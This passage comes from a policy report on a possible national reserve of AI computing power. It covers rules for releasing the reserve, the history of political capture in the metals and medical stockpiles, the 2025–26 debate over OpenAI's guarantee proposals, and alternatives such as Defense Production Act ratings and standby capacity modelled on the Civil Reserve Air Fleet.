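The next decision is whose work to stop. Stopping research costs little if users have saved their progress. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, three days on 4,000 accelerators are worth about $790,000, or roughly $200 a machine. That is less than 1% of an accelerator's purchase price, whereas the earlier break-even calculation allowed for interruptions costing once or twice that price. Those larger figures apply to a blockade that lasts for years, so a short release is much easier to justify. The estimate leaves out the cost of missed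 deadlines and lost unsaved work. The government could copy the oil exchange and repay users with extra time. At the exchange's 2026 rate, a researcher who lost 72 hours would get back about 90.

The emergency users then need their models and data. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link. A hospital group with a petabyte of records would need more than nine days on the same link, or about 22 hours on one ten times as fast. If the attack has damaged the network, staff may have to drive the data over on disks. Data from the attacked cloud may also carry the attackers' software, so staff would have to check it before connecting it to the other 6,000 machines. The government would save the most time by keeping current models on site and copying essential data there every night, but it would need the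 model companies' agreement and the hospitals' trust.

Now suppose the agencies want to search 5,000 grid programs for flaws, at 40 GPU-hours each. Other users have claims too:

| Task | Accelerators if the search takes three days | Accelerators if it takes six days |
|---|---|---|
| Search the grid software | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| Trace the attackers for the armed forces | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restore hospital systems | 900 | 900 |
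| Check bank payments for fraud | 600 | 600 |
| Total wanted | 5,300 | 3,900 |
| Available | 4,000 | 4,000 |

American law already has a system for ranking defence orders. Orders rated DO come before unrated commercial orders, and orders rated DX, for programmes the President considers of the highest national priority, come before both. If the grid search and the military task were rated DX, they would get 3,800 accelerators, leaving 200 for the hospitals and banks. Because orders with the same rating have equal priority, the ratings would not help divide the accelerators if all four tasks were rated DX.

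Ratings also leave out time, which is often the better thing to ration. If the search takes six days, there is room for everyone, and engineers who search the 2,500 most important programs first will still finish those by the end of the third day. The electricity companies know enough about the grid to pick those programs, and the health department knows enough about the hospitals to judge whether they can wait. The data centre's managers probably don't know enough to do either. As in the 1965 order, one official could open the reserve while departments decided how to share it, but the departments would have only hours to decide, so they would need a ranking agreed in advance.

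A release of metal ends when the metal leaves the warehouse, but a compute release continues until the users give the machines back, and emergency users will always have more programs to search. Officials in the 1970s extended loans of stockpile metal several times, and the 120-day oil release of 2026 was still running in late November. The "significant incident" law ends a declaration after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it, which is far too long for a compute release. An emergency under the general statute lasts a year and can be renewed without limit, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later. A compute law might limit the first order to a week, require a new decision for each further week, and assign that decision to someone other than the emergency users.

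### A narrow rule or a broad one

The table compares two possible rules for opening a compute reserve, one copied from the metals stockpile and one from the oil reserve. How each would apply is partly guesswork, because both depend on what findings the President is willing to make.

| Event | National defence only | Any serious shortage, as for oil |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attack on the power grid | Opens | Opens |
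| Criminals lock a hospital chain's records | Opens only if the President finds a defence need | Opens if the harm is wide enough |
| Storm floods a commercial data centre | Stays shut in most cases | Opens |
| Blockade of Taiwan | Opens for defence work and essential civilian needs | Opens for a wider range of users |
| Rents rise by a fifth in a month | Stays shut | Might open |

The last row describes what happened to the H100 in the late summer of 2026. With a price test like the one for oil, officials would have been under pressure to keep the reserve open for most of the year. Opening it would have achieved nothing, because the displaced users would have rented machines elsewhere and pushed rents back up. High rents are therefore a poor reason to open a reserve, though they may justify a government building more data centres.

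The best argument for a narrow rule on opening a reserve is much weaker for compute than for oil. Oil sold in a mild shortage is unavailable in a severe one, whereas accelerators used in one emergency remain available for the next, apart from some ageing. Frequent use might, however, exhaust the patience of the peacetime users who help pay for the machines.

The computing time these users lose would have little effect on whether a chip is worth holding. One two-week interruption in ten years takes away about 0.4% of their computing, and two every year take away about 8%. In the earlier break-even table, a chip with some paid work was worth holding if the yearly chance of a cut-off was at least 9%. Losing 8% of its income raises that threshold to just over 9%. But if the interruptions drove all its users away, the threshold would be 15%, the same as for an idle chip. The government could reduce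 the risk of losing users by publishing the terms in advance and charging less for time that it may interrupt, as commercial clouds do.

These differences suggest that a reserve should be open to many kinds of users, but only in narrow circumstances. A criminal attack on hospitals could kill more people than a foreign attack on a military supplier, yet a law based on national defence would delay help to the hospitals while lawyers argued over whether they qualified. A better test would be whether an essential task will fail within days without the reserve's machines and no others are available. That test excludes requests based only on higher rental prices for computing or an agency's wish for newer chips for everyday work.

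Officials need to practice using any rule for opening a reserve. They opened the metals stock so rarely that few of them are likely to have done it more than once. The Energy Department sold five million barrels of oil in 2014 partly to test whether its pumps, pipelines and paperwork worked. A similar test for a compute reserve, taking 4,000 accelerators from their users for one day, would cost about $260,000 in computing time. It would show whether the users had saved their work, whether the models ran, and how long officials took to agree on who went first.

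## Political capture of stockpiles, and the risk for compute reserves

Political capture occurs when groups such as suppliers and budget writers steer a reserve's purchases, sales or rules to serve their own ends instead of its stated purpose. These groups have an interest in the reserve every year because its managers keep buying and selling, whereas users such as hospitals and arms factories think about it mostly when they need it.

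Asking whether officials would have made a purchase or sale on the stated requirement alone can help identify political capture. If planners need 10,000 tonnes of a metal and hold 4,000, buying another 1,000 passes this test, even if a mine owner lobbied for the order and profited from it. If they already hold 12,000, the requirement cannot explain the purchase. A refusal to sell a surplus can also fail the test.

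Officials can also raise a requirement to justify a purchase, so it matters when and why the requirement changed. A failed test does not prove that a policy was bad. A government may have good reasons to save a mining town, but it should then ask Congress for money for that purpose, so that legislators can compare the cost with that of other ways of helping.

### Lead and zinc in the 1950s

Lead and zinc prices fell after the Korean War, and many American mines closed. In May 1954 the Tariff Commission, which advised the President on trade, recommended higher duties on both metals. In the *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President* (1954), John Foster Dulles objected that a tariff would hurt Canada and Mexico and damage relations with Latin America. He urged Eisenhower to buy lead and zinc for the stockpile instead. He wrote that this would protect the country in an emergency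 and "incidentally" prevent hardship in the mines.

The stockpile hardly needed more of either metal. Renshaw, in *United States Foreign Economic Policy with Special Reference to Lead and Zinc*, a 1964 doctoral thesis, describes how officials made room for it. In June 1954 an official at the Office of Defense Mobilization, which set the goals, pointed out that the stockpile had already reached its minimum goals for both and would soon exceed them by about 50,000 tons each. In July the government adopted a rule that the long-term goal for a metal should cover at least one year's normal American use. The rule raised only three goals:

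| Metal | Minimum goal (tons) | One year's normal use (tons) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 700,000 | 1,200,000 | 71% |
| Zinc | 740,000 | 1,100,000 | 49% |
| Antimony | 21,000 | 38,000 | 81% |

Officials defended the rule by saying that an attack might destroy ports or that strikes might stop production. Both were possible, but a year's peacetime use has no particular connection with what a country would lack in a war. The order of events also suggests that relief for the miners came first. In March, Felix Wormser, an assistant secretary of the Interior, wrote that the new stockpile policy could give "speedy, but temporary relief" to the lead and zinc mines. In April, Eisenhower (1954) ordered in *Memorandum by the President to the Director of the Office of Defense* that buyers prefer newly mined American metal and spread out their purchases so that mines could stay open or reopen.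 The budget director wondered whether this was really a price-support programme. The purchases fail the test because officials enlarged the requirement after deciding to help the miners.

There was a respectable argument for buying metal to keep mines open. An idle mine floods and deteriorates, so a government that expects a war may want its mines working beforehand. But this argument sets no limit on the stock, since the government would have to keep buying for as long as the mines were in trouble, however much metal it already held.

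Buying metal was also a clumsy way to help marginal mines. The four largest producers did about 90% of the business and were profitable anyway. Buyers could not easily tell American metal from foreign, and zinc imports rose from 621,000 tons in 1954 to 794,000 in 1957, though a busy economy probably explains part of the increase. The price of zinc rose from 10.7 cents a pound to 13.5 cents in 1956, then fell to 10.3 cents in 1958 after the purchases ended. Eisenhower acknowledged in his *Letter to Jere Cooper, Chairman, House Ways and Means Committee* (1957) that the miners' distress had returned once the stockpile reached its goals.

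Eisenhower's advisers discussed the stockpile's political uses frankly in private. In January 1956 the National Security Council considered whether the stockpile should cover a five-year war or a three-year one. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), Eisenhower said stockpile purchases had helped the lead and zinc industries through "dire distress". Dulles added that relations with Mexico might almost have broken down if the United States had not bought Mexican metal. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey answered that if the government was subsidising industries or foreign friends, it owed Congress and the public the truth. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson thought war insurance, foreign policy and help for the economy were all sound aims, but that the council was confusing them.

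Eisenhower did believe in the military case. He expected a nuclear war to leave American ports in ruins for three or four years, and he remembered the desperate search for tin and manganese in the Second World War. He also thought the government would save money by buying while metals were cheap. The council kept the five-year goals but gave priority to the materials needed for the first three years. Political capture is harder to detect when a leader sincerely believes in the requirement, as Eisenhower did, because he has both military and political motives for the same purchases.

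### The surplus and the Senate inquiry

By the end of 1958 the US government had about $8 billion worth of materials in store or on order, roughly twice its maximum goals, according to the State Department's *Proposed Policy on Strategic Materials*. Selling the surplus proved difficult. Renshaw recounts that in March 1958 the Office of Defense Mobilization refused to let the government sell some substandard aluminium because the market was weak. The amount was less than 7,000 tons, while American smelters made about two million tons a year. In March 1962 the Interior Department blocked a sale of tungsten to makers of electric lamps, although the government held 161 million pounds against a maximum goal of 50 million. One of them, Sylvania, bought its tungsten abroad.

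Kennedy (1962) made the surplus a public issue that January in *The President's News Conference*. He said the stock was worth $7.7 billion, nearly $3.4 billion more than emergency needs required, and that the government had acquired more than seven times what it could use of some materials. He called the excess a potential source of "unconscionable profits" and said the secrecy around the programme invited mismanagement, but when a reporter asked whether he was alleging wrongdoing, he said no.

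Much of the surplus probably came from a change in war planning rather than political influence. Kennedy's figures imply needs of about $4.3 billion for a three-year war, the length planners had assumed since 1958. Before that, they had assumed a five-year war. Scaling the needs in proportion to the war's length gives about $7.2 billion, which would have left a surplus of only $0.5 billion. This estimate is rough, and officials had inflated some goals, but a change of plan can suddenly turn much of a large stock into surplus. Time reported that Kennedy himself had supported stockpiling in eight of nine votes as a senator.

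Kennedy asked Senator Stuart Symington, who had run the stockpile programme in 1950 and 1951, to investigate it. The inquiry's main target was Humphrey, whose family controlled the M. A. Hanna Company. He had kept his Hanna shares while he was Treasury Secretary and was warning his colleagues against disguised subsidies.

The United States needed nickel for jet aircraft but produced none in 1952, so the Truman administration negotiated to open Hanna's idle mine in Oregon. The two sides signed four days before Eisenhower took office. Time's *Bunk! Baloney!* reports that the government bought the ore at $6 a ton and advanced about $22 million for a smelter, which Hanna later acquired for $1.7 million. Humphrey put the profit at $7.5 million or more, roughly double what Hanna had invested. He told the senators that the charges of profiteering were "bunk", and that by 1965 the government would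 have 94.7 million pounds of nickel at 71 cents a pound, compared with a market price of about 75 cents.

According to The News-Review's *Solon Says Stockpiling Report Was Slanted By Administration* (1963), Symington's report put Hanna's windfall on the smelter alone at more than $17 million. It estimated that the government had risked losing more than $30 million, while Hanna had risked nothing. The subcommittee split three to three on approving the report, with the Democrat Strom Thurmond joining two Republicans against it, but Symington published it anyway. Senator Glenn Beall, a Republican, called it "slanted" because it concentrated on 1954 to 1958, although stockpiling had begun under Truman. Another Republican released a letter in which Eisenhower defended his policies as necessary in the national interest.

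The nickel purchases pass the test, since the country needed nickel and had none of its own. That need did not justify handing over a smelter cheaply, but officials had little bargaining power because there was no other American nickel mine. The report's charge about the Calumet & Hecla copper company comes closer to capture. Symington's staff found that Humphrey and two other senior officials had arranged a deal in 1955 that brought the company a $5.5 million windfall, partly by forgiving late deliveries. If they were right, the company got more money for copper that reached the stockpile late.

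The evidence about favours to particular firms came out of a partisan fight, and the accused answered some of it. The evidence about lead and zinc is stronger because it comes from the officials' own papers.

### Ores into alloys

The programme to turn the stockpile's chromite and manganese ores into ferroalloys is harder to judge, because officials openly gave two reasons for it. Steelmakers would need ferroalloys in a war, and the country would need furnaces to make them. President Reagan ordered the programme in 1982, during a recession that was closing American mines and metal plants. Between 1984 and 1994, according to the National Research Council, contractors upgraded about 2.4 million tons of ore, of which a little under 1.4 million was chromite and the rest manganese. The government paid for the work with surplus stockpile materials, which probably drew less attention than a new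 appropriation would have.

If the requirement included working furnaces, the upgrading program met it in the early years. The stockpile had ore, steelmakers needed alloys, and a furnace that closed in 1983 might not have been available in a war. By 1993, though, GAO judged further upgrading unnecessary, so it benefited only the furnace owners. Officials who wanted to keep furnaces open should have stated how much capacity the country needed and for how long, and compared the upgrading contracts with direct payments to the owners.

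A compute reserve could run into the same problem if Congress told its managers to prefer chips from American factories. Keeping a factory in Arizona busy may be worth paying for, particularly if the reserve is meant for a blockade of Taiwan. But if managers size their orders to suit the factory, the reserve may end up with chips it has no use for.

### Budget writers

Sales can also fail the test of wartime need. When Nixon's officials were preparing the budget for fiscal 1971, they planned to raise $1 billion from the stockpile. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Emergency Preparedness*, Lincoln told the President that the chances of raising that much were "remote", partly because the previous administration had already sold most of what was easy to sell. The agency that ran the sales had estimated receipts of only $221.6 million. Whatever the merits of selling, such a round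 target was evidently not based on an estimate of what the country would need in a war.

In 1973 the National Security Council removed civilian needs from the stockpile's goals, which enlarged the surplus available for sale. One can reasonably suspect that the budget prompted the change, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

The great sell-off after the Cold War raised $6.1 billion between fiscal 1992 and 2006. The National Research Council accounted for $5.9 billion of the proceeds from 1993 to 2005:

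| Use of the money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | $2,225 million | 38% |
| Military operations and maintenance | $1,450 million | 24% |
| Added to the stockpile's Transaction Fund | $1,398 million | 24% |
| Running the stockpile | $759 million | 13% |
| Health and Human Services | $92 million | 2% |
| World War II Memorial | $6 million | 0.1% |

Almost two-thirds of the money therefore left the stockpile. Some of it offset the cost of changes to foreign arms sales, and some covered the military's costs of giving up radio frequencies to civilian users.

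Most of the sales pass the test. In 1992 the Pentagon could sell $3.8 billion worth of materials without falling below the requirement. Later sales depended on further cuts in the requirement, which were based on the same war scenarios the Pentagon used for the rest of its planning. The legal ban on using the stockpile for budgetary purposes did little to restrain Congress, because the sales were also justified on defence grounds.

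The difficulty began when Congress set revenue targets and assigned the proceeds from particular materials to particular programmes, with 11 commodities assigned to the arms-sales costs alone. If a stockpile manager had decided in 2000 to keep one of those materials, another programme would have been left short of money. The proceeds could also have paid for materials that the stockpile lacked, but it bought nothing between 1997 and 2007.

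Old chips are worth little, so budget writers would probably capture a compute reserve in a different way, and might come to rely on its rental income. At October's rental price for an H100, 4,000 accelerators could earn up to $96 million a year. If Congress had already spent that money, managers would have a reason not to interrupt paying users, even in an emergency. Congress could also delay replacing the chips, which would save money immediately and do no visible harm until the reserve was needed.

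### Vaccines and masks

The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of medicines and medical supplies, resembles a compute reserve more than the metals stock does, because its goods expire. Hamby and Stolberg reported in the New York Times in March 2021 that, for most of the previous decade, the stockpile had spent nearly half of its budget of about $500 million a year on anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. Emergent made the only licensed anthrax vaccine in the country and spent about $3 million a year on lobbying.

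The supply of masks fared much worse. The stockpile handed out roughly 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. In early March 2020 it had about 12 million, or about a third of one per cent of the 3.5 billion that officials estimated a severe pandemic would require in a year.

Emergent argued that it had invested in protecting the public from grave threats when almost nobody else would, and that the country was better prepared as a result. This argument has some merit, since the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, the government is almost the only customer for the vaccine, and a maker without steady orders would close its plant. Former stockpile managers also explained that they had spent scarce money on drugs that nobody could buy elsewhere, whereas masks were an ordinary commercial product.

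The vaccine purchases pass the narrowest reading of the test, because the stockpile never held more than the official requirement of 75 million doses, enough to give 25 million people three each. But the vaccine lasted about four years and cost around $31 a dose under a 2016 contract. Replacing a quarter of 75 million doses every year would have cost about $580 million, roughly the stockpile's whole budget. With a requirement that large, the stockpile could spend almost any amount on vaccine and still appear to fall short. Because several requirements were unmet, a better test is whether a planner with no supplier to please would have spent the next dollar on vaccine or on masks. By 2019, another few million dollars' worth of masks would probably have done more good, though this is much easier to see after Covid-19.

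### Who would sell compute to the government

Chips in a reserve would need replacing about as often as the vaccine did. The $9 billion reserve in the earlier cost estimate would need $1.8 billion of replacements a year, so its suppliers would have a strong reason to defend it in Congress. Most of the money would go to Nvidia and to the few cloud companies and AI developers that could offer the government running capacity.

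Suppliers of compute could also influence the requirement more directly than Hanna or Emergent could. Nvidia decides when to release a better chip, and an AI company decides which chips its newest model needs. When intelligence agencies couldn't run the latest version of ChatGPT in the spring of 2026, their old chips still worked as well as ever. OpenAI then asked Congress for a "refreshable" reserve. The request may have been right, but OpenAI had helped create the need for a remedy that benefited it.

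Two features of compute reduce the risk of political capture. Private customers buy the same chips, so auditors can compare the government's price with the market price, which they couldn't do for a vaccine with one seller and one buyer. And if a reserve's machines do ordinary work, their users will soon complain about bad ones, whereas nobody was using the stockpiled tungsten or anthrax vaccine from day to day.

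The reserve's purpose also matters. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) suggested an "American AI Leadership Reserve", in which the government would sign long-term contracts for the compute needed to keep the country ahead in AI. Leadership is an even looser requirement than keeping mines working was in 1954. A planner can estimate how many accelerators it takes to search the power grid's software in three days, but the goal of staying ahead of China could justify almost any number.

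### The dispute over guarantees

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and server makers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) reported that the letter also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for the industry's suppliers, and a strategic reserve of the raw materials used in AI systems. On 5 November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told an interviewer that the government could provide the guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

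Friar soon withdrew the remark. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. In the same post he suggested a national reserve of computing power for the government's own benefit. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects to hit $20 billion in annual revenue* (2025) notes that he thought low-interest public loans could help pay for it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout.

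In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that he had refused guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not for the AI industry as a whole, which would also benefit OpenAI (Warren, 2026). She estimated that the company's revenue could fall up to $300 billion short of the $1.4 trillion it had promised to spend over eight years. Her estimate counts only revenue from 2028 onwards. Adding the $30 billion that OpenAI expected in 2026 and the $60 billion it expected in 2027 would narrow the gap to at most $210 billion, but the company also has to pay staff and other costs from its revenue.

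Guarantees and reserves differ in what the public gets. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre, and a federal guarantee cuts its interest rate from 9% to 5%. The company saves $400 million a year, while the public bears the risk of default and receives no computing power. With a reserve, the government spends money at once but gets machines or computing hours in return. Altman's answer therefore met part of the objection. It didn't settle who would profit from supplying the reserve, and OpenAI could be one of the sellers.

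The government might also come to share in the suppliers' profits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Such a stake would be a weak safeguard against overpaying. If a reserve overpaid OpenAI by $1 billion, the government's share of the gain would be only $50 million, and officials would have another reason to want the company to do well.

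### Would falling shares lead to a rescue?

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, which makes a rescue easier to imagine. Lower share prices make it harder for companies that depend on new money to raise it. A large government order, particularly one paid in advance, could supply the cash. Officials could sincerely defend the order as a bargain, as Eisenhower did with metals purchases.

Altman's post and OpenAI's 2026 letter predate the fall, so neither was a response to it, and Altman had denied seeking a rescue. A later rescue plan would probably not be called one anyway. In 1954 the government aided miners by changing its stockpile goals, and it could rescue AI companies by raising the number of accelerators needed for national defence.

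There was little market case for such a plan at the end of November. Rents for H100s and H200s were still rising, so data centres had customers even though investors were selling shares. A reserve that bought chips then would have competed with other users rather than taken unwanted machines. A rescue would become more tempting if rents collapsed too.

Federal purchases of compute could not save the whole industry, but they could keep one smaller company in business. OpenAI's commitments alone are about $175 billion a year, and the intelligence agencies' $9 billion request is 5% of that. Time reported that the government practically created Harvey Aluminum, the country's fourth-largest aluminium producer. It guaranteed the $44 million loan that started the company and promised to buy up to 54,000 tons of its 75,000-ton capacity (72%) each year from 1959 to 1964. Harvey ran at full capacity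 during a slump, while the rest of the industry ran at 77%. A cloud company with a guaranteed loan and a government contract for 72% of its machines would be in much the same position.

### Safeguards

Published requirements would have been most useful in 1954. The Office of Defense Mobilization gave Congress a full, secret report on every material twice a year, but the public saw only a summary. Time's *Strategic Stockpile* complained that year that secrecy left nobody able to judge how well the programme was run, and doubted that Russia would gain much from knowing how much aluminium or talc was in store. If the goals had been public, anyone could have noticed that the lead goal rose by 71% in the same summer that Eisenhower turned down the miners' tariff.

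Officials could publish the tasks a compute reserve must perform, the deadlines and the method of calculation, and keep secret only details that would help an attacker. They should do this before they buy anything. Publication is not enough, though. The Pentagon's assumption that it would need no platinum appeared in an official report to Congress and was still adopted.

Open bidding helps only if several suppliers can compete. Hanna had the only nickel mine and Emergent the only licensed vaccine. A tender for a particular Nvidia chip would have the same weakness, even if a dozen dealers submitted prices, because all the chips would come from Nvidia. Officials could instead ask for a result, such as a search of 5,000 grid programs within three days on a secure site. Google could then bid with its own chips against companies that use Nvidia's, and a company with older accelerators could offer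 more of them. Some classified software may run on only one kind of chip, and for that work officials would have to negotiate the price and compare it with what private customers pay.

Bidding also protects only the government. In *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (Brookings, 2025), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, recalls that the government subsidised the transcontinental railways and obtained low rates for its own freight. Farmers in towns with a single line sometimes paid twice as much per unit for a short haul as others paid for a longer haul on a competitive route. Wheeler wants any public support for AI infrastructure to require open access on fair terms. A reserve contract could similarly forbid a supplier from charging universities and small companies more to recover a discount given to the government.

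Independent audits have uncovered a good deal, but usually late. Symington's subcommittee examined contracts that were seven to nine years old, and an accelerator of that age would probably have been scrapped. A compute reserve therefore needs an audit before each round of replacements. GAO would be a better auditor than a congressional committee, because opponents can more easily dismiss a committee's findings as partisan, as Republicans did Symington's. The auditors should be able to find out whether last year's chips can still do the required tasks, because suppliers will always have newer ones to sell.

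A ban on price support is probably the weakest safeguard, because officials rarely buy something for the stated purpose of raising its price and can nearly always give a defence reason. A limit on quantity would be easier to enforce. Managers could buy whenever chips were cheap, but only up to a requirement published at least a year earlier, and Congress would have to vote openly to raise it sooner. The government could then take advantage of low prices without basing its requirement on them. The delay would be a bigger problem for compute than for lead, because the world's stock of AI computing power more than triples in a year. Congress would therefore have to vote on exceptions fairly often, and suppliers would certainly ask for them.

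## Alternatives to a stock: priority rights, standby capacity and reserves of inputs

Most alternatives to a stock give the government a claim on goods, machines or factories that private companies own and use. Because the government doesn't buy the chips, it can't be sold too many, and the companies pay the holding costs and replace what goes out of date. Such a claim costs little in a year without an emergency, but in an emergency the government can get only what the companies still have available.

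### Rated orders

The DO and DX ratings, which put defence orders ahead of commercial ones, come from the Defense Production Act of 1950. An agency rates an order by including the rating, a delivery date, a signature and a certifying statement in the contract. Each supplier must pass the rating on to its own American suppliers, and may not charge more for rated orders than it charges other customers.

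The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. According to BIS's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), a supplier has ten working days to accept or reject an order with the top DX rating, and 15 for one with the lower DO rating. Both deadlines are too long for a five-day cyberattack, though the regulation sets deadlines of six or twelve hours for some disaster-response orders.

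The priority rating that Robert Gates gave mine-resistant vehicles is a good example of what the system can do. His memo of 1 June 2007 gave them priority for tyres as well as steel (Rutherford, 2007, *Gates Approves DX Rating for MRAP*). Monthly output rose from fewer than a hundred vehicles in early summer to more than a thousand in December. The rating wasn't the only cause, because the Pentagon also spent heavily, bought from several manufacturers at once and worked to widen the supply of steel and tyres.

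A DX rating is powerful because few programmes have one. In November 2007 nine had one, including the Trident missile and the President's helicopters (Department of Defense, 2007). DO ratings go on the vast majority of Pentagon contracts, so they put a weapon ahead of commercial goods but not ahead of other weapons.

Manufacturers would fill a rated order for accelerators quickly while the factories were running. Nvidia sells more than three million a year, or over 8,000 a day. An order for 15,000, the smaller shortfall in the hypothetical blockade, would take less than two days of its output, and one for 235,000 would take about a month. Other customers would have to wait, but the government would not need to store any accelerators.

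The order would achieve much less once Taiwan's factories stopped. BIS explains that ratings bind every company located in the United States, whoever owns it, but have no legal force abroad, so they would bind TSMC's plant in Arizona but not its plants in Taiwan. A foreign subsidiary could choose to honour a rating, but it would lack the regulation's protection against claims from customers whose orders it delayed. When the Arizona plant began making wafers for Blackwell chips in October 2025, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Until American plants can do that in quantity, a rating could give the government priority for chips that cannot be finished in the United States.

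Goods on order can also serve as a reserve. The National Research Council records that between 1942 and 1944 the President redirected one material to war production before it reached the stockpile, and that officials did the same on a large scale during the Korean War. An agency that received accelerators every month could likewise send the next batch to its most urgent task, and the chips would always be current. Folks, an expert interviewed in the National Academies' *Why Experts Are Calling for a New Strategy*, advises the Pentagon to work closely with chip designers so that it is among the first to order each new generation. That would have helped the intelligence agencies in 2026. In a blockade, however, deliveries would run out within weeks.

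Most of the Act's powers will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again. They were due to expire on 30 September, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date as part of a stopgap spending bill, which became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House bill would extend the Act for five years but allow rated orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the bill passed committee by 41 votes to none in April and had no Senate counterpart as of August. Under that bill, an agency that needed priority only because it had ordered its Blackwell chips too late would find it harder to get, although a President might try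 to rely on one of the many national emergencies already in force.

### Using the Act to obtain GPUs

The most detailed plan for applying the Act to AI chips is in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024). The plan is meant more to increase competition than to prepare for emergencies. A few companies dominate cloud computing, and a public cloud would give researchers and start-ups an alternative. But the legal route would be the same for a reserve.

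The government could first buy GPUs under the part of the Act that allows purchases to protect industrial capacity essential to defence. The President would have to find that GPUs are essential, that they would otherwise be in short supply, and that buying them is the most practical remedy. Purchases above $50 million need an act of Congress. The President can waive all these requirements by finding that a shortfall would severely impair national defence, and Dodge notes that Presidents often do so.

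Money is the tighter limit. The fund that pays for such purchases can't carry more than $750 million from one year to the next. At $30,000 for an H100, the highest price Dodge gives, that would buy about 25,000 chips and leave nothing for servers, buildings or power. The House bill would raise the cap to $2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of what the intelligence agencies asked for in 2026.

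Dodge's second step is to rate the order so that the government gets its chips first. In his account, the government must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that it can't otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service reads the Act the same way. But the Act's wording requires those findings only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, and the Pentagon rates most of its contracts without them. An agency that wanted GPUs for its own use could probably rate its orders without them too, if its programme had approval.

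The findings would matter for a stronger tool in the priorities regulation, the "set-aside", which the government can issue to oblige a company to keep part of its capacity free for future rated orders. A set-aside imposed on cloud companies is the closest equivalent in existing law to the right over 5% of commercial accelerators in the blockade example. In 2026 the government could easily have proved scarcity, but it would have been harder to prove that the alternatives would cause more hardship than the set-aside, because the set-aside takes machines from the same market.

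Dodge concedes that buying scarce chips could displace important private uses in the near term, and quotes a 2022 GAO warning that a customer left without chips might be a maker of lifesaving medical equipment. He expects new factories to ease the pressure eventually, but in a cut-off they would help only if they were already running and outside Taiwan.

Competitors that share out work usually risk an antitrust case, but the Act also protects companies that do so under a voluntary agreement with the government. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of defense for industrial base policy, said in June 2026 that he wanted to use such agreements to let companies "essentially collude" on supply problems (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Cloud companies could use one to settle who would take over a hospital's computing if one of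 them went down. In a blockade they could agree how to share the accelerators already in the country, but they couldn't get any more.

### The airlines' bargain

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the Pentagon set up in the early 1950s after the Berlin airlift, is voluntary, whereas rated orders compel a supplier. Airlines pledge particular aircraft by contract, with crews and maintenance, in three stages that run from a regional crisis to full mobilisation. They use the aircraft for their own business until the Pentagon activates a stage, and then have a day or two to make them available. The government pays for the flights. In exchange for their pledge, airlines may compete for the military's peacetime transport contracts and, since the 1990s, for contracts to carry federal employees on ordinary routes.

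The Pentagon first activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in August 1990, almost forty years after it was created. It called up the first stage then and the second in January 1991, and civilian aircraft carried more than 60% of the troops who flew to the Gulf War and about a quarter of the air cargo. It used the first stage again before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in August 2021 it called up 18 airliners for the evacuation from Afghanistan. After the Gulf War, some airlines complained that competitors had taken their customers while their aircraft were away, which is partly why the government improved the rewards for taking part.

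Standby capacity for compute would cost much less than a stock. Suppose a cloud company pledges 10,000 H100s, which could earn about $240 million a year at October's rent of $2.74 an hour each. The government might pay 5% of that, or $12 million, as a standby fee, plus the full rent for any hours it used. Buying the same chips at $30,000 each and leaving them idle would cost about $105 million in the first year, assuming that they lost 30% of their value and that interest and storage cost another 5% of the purchase price. The 5% fee is a guess, but standby capacity could still be cheaper than buying if the fee were several times higher.

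Whether companies would sign is less certain. Military charters matter a great deal to some airlines, but Amazon or Microsoft would hardly notice an extra federal contract. Smaller cloud companies, whose lenders like to see a steady customer, would probably be keener, but their data centres may not be the ones the government most needs.

Pledges would help with a blockade of Taiwan only at first. In the earlier example, a right to 5% of 5 million commercial machines was enough for the first year, but not the second. If essential demand kept growing 3.3-fold a year, users who started with 100,000 accelerators would need about 1.09 million after two years. With 5% of machines failing each year, they would have about 90,000 of their own and 226,000 pledged ones, or 29% of what they needed. To fill the gap, the government would have to raise its claim from 5% to 22% of the country's commercial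 accelerators. If demand grew by only 10% a year, the original pledge would be ample for much longer.

### The consortium of 2020 and the blueprint of 2021

The United States pooled computers for an emergency in March 2020, when government laboratories, universities and companies formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which offered researchers free use of their supercomputers and cloud services. By October 2021 it had 43 members and more than 600 petaflops of computing power, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). If that figure refers to high-precision arithmetic, as supercomputer ratings usually do, it equals the peak output of roughly 18,000 H100s.

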